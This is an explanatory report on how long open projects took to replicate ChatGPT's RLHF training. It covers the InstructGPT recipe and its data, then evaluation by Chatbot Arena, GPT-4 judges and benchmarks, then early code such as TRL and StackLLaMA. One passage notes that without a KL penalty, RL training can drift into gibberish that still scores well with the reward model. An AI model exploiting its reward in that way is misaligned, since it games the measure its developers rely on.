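# How long open projects took to replicate ChatGPT's training with human feedback

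## What ChatGPT's imitators had to rebuild

ChatGPT is a conversational AI assistant that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It answers typed questions, drafts and edits text and computer code, and can use earlier parts of a conversation in its replies. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that it reached one million users within five days and 100 million within two months.

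ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI turned that model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developers train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly.

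Groups outside OpenAI soon tried to build a similar open assistant, and OpenAI had already described the method. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) stated that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier family of instruction-following models, with slight differences in how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described InstructGPT that March, almost nine months earlier, including the loss functions, the number of prompts at each stage and the learning rates. However, OpenAI did not release most of what the method requires.

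### The training recipe

Training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. For InstructGPT this was GPT-3, in three sizes up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). A base model continues text, and a useful answer is only one possible continuation. Jan Leike, who co-led the project at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Given a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line on a random webpage.

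Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the base model to reproduce them. The answers can be short: for prompts that labelers had written themselves, the average was 38 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over this data, even though the models began to overfit after one, because further passes still raised human ratings. (For the models that went on to reinforcement learning they did something else, namely two passes with 10% of ordinary pretraining text mixed in. That detail sits in an appendix, and a replication could easily miss it.)

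The developers then collect preference data, which are records of the answers people prefer. InstructGPT's labelers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number *r*. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

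$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, this is a prediction that a labeler has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did prefer it and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other one, in which case training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers labelers wrote themselves averaged zero.

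Two practical findings from this stage would have taken an outsider some time to rediscover. Shuffling all the pairs into one large dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch fixed this. Ouyang and colleagues also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of assistant, because they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

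The last stage is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while limiting how far any one update can go. The quantity to maximize is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

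Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes answer *y*, and π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model would write it. The second term penalizes the model in training for drifting from the starting model. Without this penalty, training can end in gibberish that scores well, according to *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer that the model-hosting company Hugging Face first published nine days after ChatGPT's release.

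InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so an answer loses one point of reward when it becomes *e*<sup>50</sup> times more likely than it was under the starting model. This penalty is stricter than it looks because the ratio multiplies from token to token. A 200-token answer reaches that ratio if each token becomes 28% more likely on average.

The models OpenAI called InstructGPT had one more term in the training objective, which rewarded them for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. PPO alone had made the models worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the extra term reversed most of that decline. A faithful copy therefore also needs a sample of the base model's pretraining text.

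PPO is the awkward part of the recipe to run because it needs four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model for the penalty, the reward model, and a "value function" that estimates how much reward to expect. Even so, SFT and PPO together take little computation compared with pretraining. For the 175-billion-parameter model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. An organization that already had a base model of GPT-3's quality could add the rest with less than 2% of the original computation, though it would also have to pay the people involved.

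### InstructGPT's data and results

The people were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The table gives the training prompts for each stage.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Submitted by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
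| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The rankings expand to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. The rankings were noisy, with labelers agreeing with each other 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler to save money. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other labelers.

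The customer prompts may be the hardest data to copy. Four fifths of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. Labelers had to write the prompts for the first model because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. OpenAI therefore needed a working assistant to collect the prompts that trained a better one, and outside groups without a product had no similar source of prompts.

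Public datasets were a poor substitute for InstructGPT's training data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to subject matter. Classification and question answering are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, but they made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

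The result that most encouraged small projects was that labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, which is evidence that the models had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who had.

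The 1.3-billion-parameter model was compared with a base model that had never been trained to follow instructions, on prompts of the kind InstructGPT had trained on, so the result doesn't show that 1.3 billion parameters were enough for a ChatGPT. In its post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the procedure as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, with limited power to teach new ones.

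Research at Anthropic, a rival company, supports the same conclusion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that after RLHF their small models did worse across a range of standard tests, while their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on the same tests when given no worked examples. This suggests that RLHF could train a small model to give answers people like while making it less capable in other ways.

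### What OpenAI changed for ChatGPT

Training ChatGPT required conversations as well as single instructions. OpenAI had human trainers write dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. For the comparisons, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. The base model was from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022.

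John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that dialogue helped because people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like. "Complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" was a vaguer task for both labelers and models. By his account, the switch to chat improved the data, and any imitator could make the same switch at no cost.

The repeated rounds of labeling and training were harder to imitate. Bai and colleagues tried something similar at Anthropic, retraining their models about once a week on new comparisons of the latest model's answers, and found that their workers judged the models significantly better as a result. Preference data goes partly out of date as the model improves, because the model no longer writes the answers that people judged. To follow the full procedure, a group therefore needed labelers available for months, not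 just a single purchase of labels.

### What was public in November 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published the method, and Anthropic's version was somewhat simpler. Bai and colleagues skipped training on human-written answers and concluded that the only essential steps are collecting feedback, training the reward model (which they call a preference model) and reinforcement learning.

Some code was public too. OpenAI had released the first program for RLHF on language models in 2019, written for the TensorFlow framework. Hugging Face listed three active projects for PyTorch, the framework most researchers had moved to. These were TRL, its offshoot TRLX, and RL4LMs. TRLX was meant to handle models of up to 33 billion parameters. None of the three had yet produced a public assistant comparable to ChatGPT.

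Open projects had few preference datasets to choose from. Hugging Face counted one large dataset for a general language model, Anthropic's, and a couple for narrower tasks. Bai and colleagues had posted its helpfulness comparisons in April 2022 and promised the harmlessness comparisons for later. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts the two parts at 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. OpenAI's older dataset is about as large, with 92,000 comparisons according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), but it covers only summaries of Reddit posts.

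Anthropic's 86,000 pairs do not look far too few next to InstructGPT's 200,000 or more, particularly since pairs from one ranking repeat much of the same information. Their content was a bigger drawback. The answers came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, which nobody outside the company could run. For the harmlessness half, workers had tried to provoke bad behavior and then picked the *more harmful* of two replies at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior.

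Hugging Face estimated that a reward model usually required about 50,000 labeled preferences, and that collecting even that many new ones would likely cost more than an academic lab could afford.

OpenAI kept nearly everything else private. Its repository for the InstructGPT paper contains a model card, samples of output on public benchmarks, and instructions for labelers, according to a copy of the front page on the software index Ecosyste.ms. It has no weights (the trained parameter values), demonstrations or comparisons. Even the general labeling instructions are the ones for the final evaluation, which told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas they had put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data.

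Outsiders knew even less about ChatGPT itself. In its announcement, OpenAI did not disclose the size of the model or the reward model, the number of dialogues or comparisons, the PPO settings or the number of training rounds. Nobody could safely use OpenAI's paid service as a reference for the published method either, because OpenAI had said in a footnote to its January 2022 post that the InstructGPT models on sale used the same feedback data but a "slightly different training method", which it would describe later.

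Imitators also needed a substitute for the weights of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI did not release. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large benchmark published in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT, compared 30 language models, 10 of which were open. The strongest open base models at the time were probably BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, and Meta's OPT, since Meta's LLaMA did not appear until February 2023. BLOOM and OPT each had a version with about 175 billion parameters, though Meta gave out the largest OPT only on application.

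Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman could not remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time, but thought that if GPT-3.5 was one of them, an outsider "could have made something decently close". Schulman believed this would have taken several rounds of training, with people editing the model's own answers. One round on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting such answers exactly, however good they are.

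## Deciding when a replication counts as done

How long an open project took to replicate ChatGPT depends on when the count starts, which version of ChatGPT is the target, how much the project has to release, and what its model has to achieve. Counting from ChatGPT's release to the first working training code gives a much shorter time than counting from the InstructGPT paper to a fully open model that people like as much as ChatGPT, though both are reasonable measures of replication time.

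### Start date

Counting from the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 would show how quickly a published method spread, but it would add almost nine months before ChatGPT's release, and there is little sign that many groups were trying to build an open assistant in that time. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed the open alternatives in June 2023 and found at least 15 that had appeared in the previous six months.

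Counting from a project's own first day would better measure how much work replication takes. However, projects often don't announce when they began, and those that start late benefit from everything others have already released. A group that began after Meta's LLaMA appeared in February 2023 had a better base model from the start, so its count would leave out the months of waiting for one, even if that wait was the main cause of delay.

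ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 has neither problem. The date is public and the same for everyone, and it is when outsiders first saw the system they would try to copy. Times counted from the release are also easy to convert to times counted from the paper. A project that finished exactly a year after the release took 12 months from ChatGPT and nearly 21 from the paper.

### Which ChatGPT

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the ChatGPT of November 2022. Until 1 March 2023, people could reach ChatGPT only through OpenAI's web interface, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023), so there was no programming interface for running large tests. On that day OpenAI began selling access to the model gpt-3.5-turbo, which became the usual stand-in for ChatGPT.

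In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo as the same model used in ChatGPT, referring to the product as of March. OpenAI also wrote that it was constantly improving its ChatGPT models and had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December, but didn't explain whether the cheaper model had the same weights as the original.

The name gpt-3.5-turbo also referred to different models at different times. OpenAI used the name for whichever version it currently recommended, and also sold the dated versions 0301 (from 1 March 2023), 0613 (June) and 1106 (November). *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on the same questions. The June version of GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a number was prime 76.2% of the time, up from 49.6% for the March version. Accuracy on a second arithmetic task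 rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, and 77.2% of the answers changed. The June version was worse at questions that require combining several facts, and it made more formatting mistakes in code.

These changes are too large to be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites the same experiments for the rates at which one version gave a different answer when asked again, 2.8% and 7.0%. But part of the improvement on prime numbers came from format. The March version tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its stated answer could be wrong even when its reasoning reached the right conclusion.

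People who simply chatted with the two versions hardly noticed a difference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, the March version had a rating of 1106 and the June version 1112, according to the December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update by LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site. (LMSYS labels the March version "0314", apparently confusing it with the March version of GPT-4, which has that name.) A gap of 6 points means voters would prefer the June version about 51% of the time.

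LMSYS reported a "strange performance drop" for the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo after more than 5,000 votes. In *GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 is worse than 0613 version*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported that the June version ranked 25th on the leaderboard and the November version 46th. A developer who compared an open model with the November version would have had an easier target, and could have announced success without improving the open model.

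These comparisons probably can't be redone. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo and its last dated version, and OpenAI's list of models still awaiting shutdown no longer includes either. Any estimate therefore has to rely on votes and test results recorded at the time.

### How much a project has to release

Projects called "open" vary widely in how much they share. Liesenfeld and colleagues scored each project on 13 features, marking each as open, partly open or closed. Five concern what people can download: the code, the base model's training data, its weights, the RLHF data and the RLHF weights. Six concern documentation, such as the license, a description of the architecture and a peer-reviewed paper. The last two concern whether the project has a software package and a programming interface.

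At most half of the projects had released their RLHF data. Many had built on a base model whose training data was undocumented, so they couldn't have been completely open. None had a peer-reviewed paper. The two most open were the volunteer project OpenAssistant and a project based on BLOOMZ, a descendant of BLOOM.

Which features matter depends on the purpose. Public code lets other groups attempt the training, while public weights give them an assistant they can run, inspect and train further, even if they can't repeat its original training. Replication in the strictest and most scientific sense requires releasing weights, data and code, because only then have outsiders been shown the whole process. Requiring this for every purpose would be odd, though, since OpenAI didn't meet that standard either.

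Liesenfeld and colleagues found that some projects trained on synthetic data, such as conversations ChatGPT had held with itself. They argued that this stretches the definition of RLHF because the feedback no longer comes directly from people. Grouping such an imitation model with one whose developers collected human preferences would be misleading, even if voters like both equally.

### Finish lines other than public votes

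A replication can reasonably be counted as done, at the earliest, when the project has working code that takes a base model through supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. This milestone is easy to date and shows that the algorithm runs, but the resulting assistant may still be useless.

Developers can instead hire people to compare their model with gpt-3.5-turbo. This is the closest match to the original standard, because OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT with its own labelers. Developers can train the raters, give them time to check facts, and have them look for harmful answers as well as unhelpful ones. But developers also choose the raters, the prompts and the version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and decide whether to publish the results.

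The choice of raters alone can matter a lot. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked two graduate students to rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger OpenAI model, and the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo, using a search engine. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website had preferred GPT-4-Turbo 76.3% of the time. The students, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison, preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Chiang and colleagues mostly attribute the lower agreement between visitors and students to visitors overlooking factual errors. If open models made more such errors than gpt-3.5-turbo, careful raters would have judged that they reached parity with it later than casual raters would have.

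Human raters are slow and expensive, so many projects in 2023 used GPT-4 as the judge. In AlpacaEval, a model responds to single instructions, and GPT-4 picks between the model's answer and that of a fixed reference model. In MT-Bench, a model answers 80 questions across eight categories and a follow-up to each question, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The follow-ups are useful because ChatGPT is a conversational product. In June 2023, the open model WizardLM-13B scored 7.12 on first questions and 5.59 on follow-ups, while gpt-3.5-turbo scored 8.08 and 7.81.

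LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. The same post says that GPT-4, as a judge, may favor the first answer it reads, longer answers, and its own answers, and that it is unreliable at grading math and reasoning. Averaging over more questions doesn't cancel out these errors. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later study of such judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

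GPT-4's bias toward its own answers is a particular worry here because an imitation model learns to write like an OpenAI model. GPT-4 might score the imitation model's answers higher partly for that reason. This could make the imitation model look closer to ChatGPT than it is, although the same bias could also favor gpt-3.5-turbo over all the other models.

Academic benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, don't need judges because the answers are already known. These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but the questions can leak into training data, and a model that answers them correctly may still be a poor assistant. The following scores from LMSYS's June 2023 post show how much the choice of measure matters.

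| Model | MT-Bench (GPT-4's grade) | MMLU (% correct) | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 70.0 | 1130 |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 | 75.6 | 1178 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 7.85 | 61.3 | 1156 |

Claude-instant, a small model from Anthropic, scored almost nine points below gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and slightly below it on MT-Bench, but the public preferred it. An open project with the same results could have announced either success or failure, depending on which measure it used.

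MMLU is especially poor at measuring what RLHF is supposed to add. In the same data, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned on conversations users shared, scored 47.1. But Vicuna's Arena rating was 182 points higher, which corresponds to voters preferring it about three times out of four.

### Ratings from public votes

Chatbot Arena opened in the spring of 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The voters don't work for the developers and don't know which models they are judging. They also bring their own questions, so it is hard to prepare a model for the test by having it memorize answers.

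The site converts votes into ratings. If a model is *d* points behind another, its expected win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A model 100 rating points behind another has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10<sup>0.25</sup>), or 36%. At 20 points behind it is 47%, and at zero it is 50%, which is parity. A tie counts as half a win. A reward model uses the same curve to turn a difference in scores into a probability, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 rating points.

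Only differences between Chatbot Arena ratings from the same date are meaningful. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the site, gave the open model Koala-13B a rating of 1082. Seven weeks later, with more models on the site, its rating was 992, although Koala had not become worse. An open model's rating from one month therefore can't be compared with gpt-3.5-turbo's from another.

At first LMSYS calculated the ratings with the Elo system from chess. After each vote, a model's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *E* is its expected result, and *K* sets the size of the step. A win over an equal opponent is worth *K*/2 points. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for a chess player who improves with practice. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve, so the order of the votes shouldn't affect its rating. Under Elo it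 did, so LMSYS had to average the ratings from 1,000 random orderings to get stable numbers.

In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model. This method assumes that each language model has a fixed strength, and finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. The formula for the expected win rate stayed the same. The average ratings hardly changed, so the switch doesn't invalidate earlier results, but the margins of error became narrower and more trustworthy. Because the method requires models that don't change, LMSYS also began to rate dated versions of proprietary models separately.

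Neither method corrects for who votes or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expect their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and the votes measure helpfulness rather than safety. Results also depend on the prompts. Using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53.3% of prompts about movie recommendations. Each topic had only 30 prompts, so these figures are rough. Still, a model can be at parity on movie recommendations and far behind on programming, and a single rating averages over both.

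Voters also like long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the two answers' differences in length, headers, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the next largest. Correcting for all four moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The correction may go too far, since some answers are long because they contain more useful material, and LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effects of length and quality. The 2023 ratings have no such correction, so an open model could have gained on gpt-3.5-turbo partly by writing more.

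Voters may also have become harder to please as better models arrived. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This is a good reason to define parity as a comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo rather than as being "good enough to satisfy users", a standard that would have become harder to meet every month.

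### The Leaderboard Illusion and the Arena's reply

A more serious accusation is that some companies had an unfair advantage. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of 27 ratings will be too high on average even if all 27 models are equally good. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclose this.)

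How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they give the gain as roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and roughly 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received scores of 1052 and 1069. LMArena, the organization now behind the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in, and adds that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap.

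That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because anyone who picks the best of many scores is exploiting the margin of error. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) complained that the Arena's first replies on Twitter had skipped this issue. In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

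The difference between the two estimates is large. In an even match, an extra 11 points raises the expected win rate from 50% to 52%, and an extra 100 raises it to 64%. The difference may not matter much for comparisons with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, since the audit by Singh and colleagues covers January 2024 to April 2025. They suspect that private testing began earlier, but have only anecdotal evidence.

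The Leaderboard Illusion's criticism of how the Arena retires models is more relevant to old ratings. The paper found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing this, and that open models were somewhat more likely to disappear. If the prompts then change, a retired model's rating still reflects the old prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through was enough to change the final ranking. LMSYS had met a similar problem in 2023, when the March version of GPT-4 was rated 49 points above the June version and it wasn't clear whether the model or the voters had changed. LMSYS had to bring the March version back to collect new votes. It is therefore much safer to compare two models that received votes during the same months than two that never overlapped.

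Singh and colleagues also showed that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain with real voters. That is fair, but practice on the site's own prompts probably helps at least a little.

Another part of the argument is about what "open" means. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the Arena's data to fully open models and 29.7% to open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total. LMArena counters a figure of 8.8% with 40.9% for "open models", which includes both kinds. The two totals are only about two percentage points apart.

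### Rules for counting the months

The remaining sections use these rules:

- Lag means the months from 30 November 2022 to the date on which an open effort met a stated standard. Where possible, that date is the day the project released its code or model. Votes arrive later, so the date of a leaderboard only gives an upper limit.
- The target is gpt-3.5-turbo in its March or June 2023 version, which voters rated almost equally. The weaker November version doesn't count.
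- Every lag comes with a degree of openness: code only, open-weight (downloadable weights), or fully open (weights, training data and training code). Imitation models are a separate category from models whose developers trained them on human preferences.
- A working pipeline and parity are separate finish lines, each with its own lag. Parity means an even chance of being preferred to gpt-3.5-turbo in blind comparisons, with ties split equally. The main evidence for it is a pair of Chatbot Arena ratings from the same snapshot, and a gap smaller than the margin of error is too close to call. Developers' own evaluations, GPT-4's grades and academic benchmarks are supporting evidence.

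## Getting the training code to run with TRL, StackLLaMA and DeepSpeed-Chat

Outsiders had public code for all three training stages within two and a half months of ChatGPT's release, and part of that code was older than ChatGPT. By the end of April 2023, a small team could run all three stages on a 13-billion-parameter base model for a few hundred dollars of rented computing. It is much less clear how good the resulting assistants were, because the two best-documented projects, StackLLaMA and DeepSpeed-Chat, never compared their models with ChatGPT.

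| Project | Release | Months from ChatGPT | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 2019 or 2020 | Before | Code for reinforcement learning |
| trlX | October 2022 | Before | The same, for larger models |
| PaLM + RLHF | By 31 December 2022 | 1.0 | Code without a trained model |
| Colossal-AI's ChatGPT code | 14 February 2023 | 2.5 | Code for all three stages |
| ChatGLM-6B | 14 March 2023 | 3.4 | Weights |
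| ColossalChat | 29 March 2023 | 3.9 | Code, fine-tuning data and weights |
| StackLLaMA | 5 April 2023 | 4.1 | Code and adapter weights |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | By 23 April 2023 | 4.7 | Code for all three stages |
| StableVicuna | 28 April 2023 | 4.9 | Weights, as changes to LLaMA's |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The Colossal-AI date comes from DataFunTalk's *Low‑Cost Open‑Source Replication of ChatGPT Using Colossal‑AI*, and Hugging Face lists the StackLLaMA post under 5 April. DeepSpeed (2023), on the project's website, dates the DeepSpeed-Chat announcement 23 April but lists the same date for the page's last update, so the code may have come out earlier in the month.

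### Code from before ChatGPT

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) started in developer Leandro von Werra's personal code repository. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a PyTorch rewrite of OpenAI's 2019 program, initially for training small models to write text with a chosen sentiment. *trlX* dates TRL to 2019, while *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a later toolkit, dates it to 2020.

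In October 2022 CarperAI, a lab within the research collective EleutherAI, released trlX, which it described as the first public implementation of RLHF that could train models with billions of parameters. A week later the lab announced that it would train and release an open model that follows instructions. Habib wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on the supercomputer of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Habib's company, Humanloop, and the data-labeling firm Scale AI would help collect the human feedback. The plan specified a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset, meaning the amount of text that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. For a model this size, that is roughly 1.4 trillion tokens.

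So at least a month before ChatGPT came out, CarperAI had PPO code, a computing sponsor and partners to supply human labels. The model seems never to have appeared. Ecosyste.ms records that CarperAI created a repository for the project on 10 October 2022 and last changed it on 8 November. The repository lists open questions, including why OpenAI chose a weight of 27.8 for the pretraining term in its objective. When Havrilla and colleagues published their paper on trlX in December 2023, the largest assistants they released with it had 20 billion parameters and used a base model from 2022. It's hard to tell from outside what went wrong with the 70-billion-parameter plan, but it wasn't a lack of reinforcement learning code.

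The first versions of trlX didn't cover the whole recipe. According to release notes on Ecosyste.ms, version 0.4 added an example based on OpenAI's earlier summarization research, version 0.5 added code for supervised fine-tuning and an example with Anthropic's preference data, and version 0.6 added PPO for LLaMA. The notes have no exact dates, so trlX may have had a complete example before Colossal-AI did.

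### The first code after ChatGPT

Philip Wang, a developer known for rebuilding unreleased AI systems, published PaLM + RLHF at the end of December 2022. Slashdot's *Other Software Projects Are Now Trying to Replicate ChatGPT* quotes TechCrunch calling it "the first open source equivalent" of ChatGPT. That description was generous, because the program came untrained and users had to supply their own text and hardware, as TechRadar's *This open source ChatGPT alternative isn't for everyone* pointed out. Google had not released the weights of PaLM, its language model, so users would have had to begin with pretraining, by far the most expensive part.

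In February, Colossal-AI, a library for training large models, offered code for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO that worked with public base models such as OPT and BLOOM. HPC-AI Tech advertised in *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI* that users could start with 1.6 GB of GPU memory, but that figure is for a model with 120 million parameters, more than 1,000 times smaller than GPT-3. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the company estimated that the original process needed at least 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, and that Colossal-AI could start training with half the hardware. The sample commands in the post run a benchmark script with "dummy" in its name, so they apparently measure speed and memory use without producing an assistant.

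### StackLLaMA and the memory cost of PPO

StackLLaMA is a Hugging Face tutorial with an accompanying model. It goes through the recipe with the smallest LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters.

Memory was the first obstacle. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters needs 70 GB for the parameters and optimizer. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in the 16-bit format bf16, and the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages per parameter to decide how far to move it, takes 8 more. Training also has to store the intermediate values of the computation, so the model doesn't fit on an 80 GB A100.

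The 70 GB covers only the model being trained. PPO also uses a frozen copy of the starting model and a reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter, they add 28 GB, for a total of 98 GB, not counting intermediate values or a separate value function.

The StackLLaMA team avoided most of this cost. They loaded the model's weights in an 8-bit format, which takes 1 byte per parameter, or 7 GB. They then froze those weights and trained a small addition to them, a method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA uses

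$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only *A* and *B*. For supervised fine-tuning the team set *r* to 16. An attention matrix in the 7-billion LLaMA is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has about 16.8 million entries, while its *A* and *B* together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Adam's 8 bytes are needed only for these. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for the entire fine-tuning setup is 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, which is 8 to 10 GB for this model.

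LoRA also lets PPO use one copy of the 7 billion weights for both the model in training and the starting model. The model in training is the frozen starting model plus an adapter (the matrices *A* and *B*), so a program can recover the starting model by ignoring the adapter.

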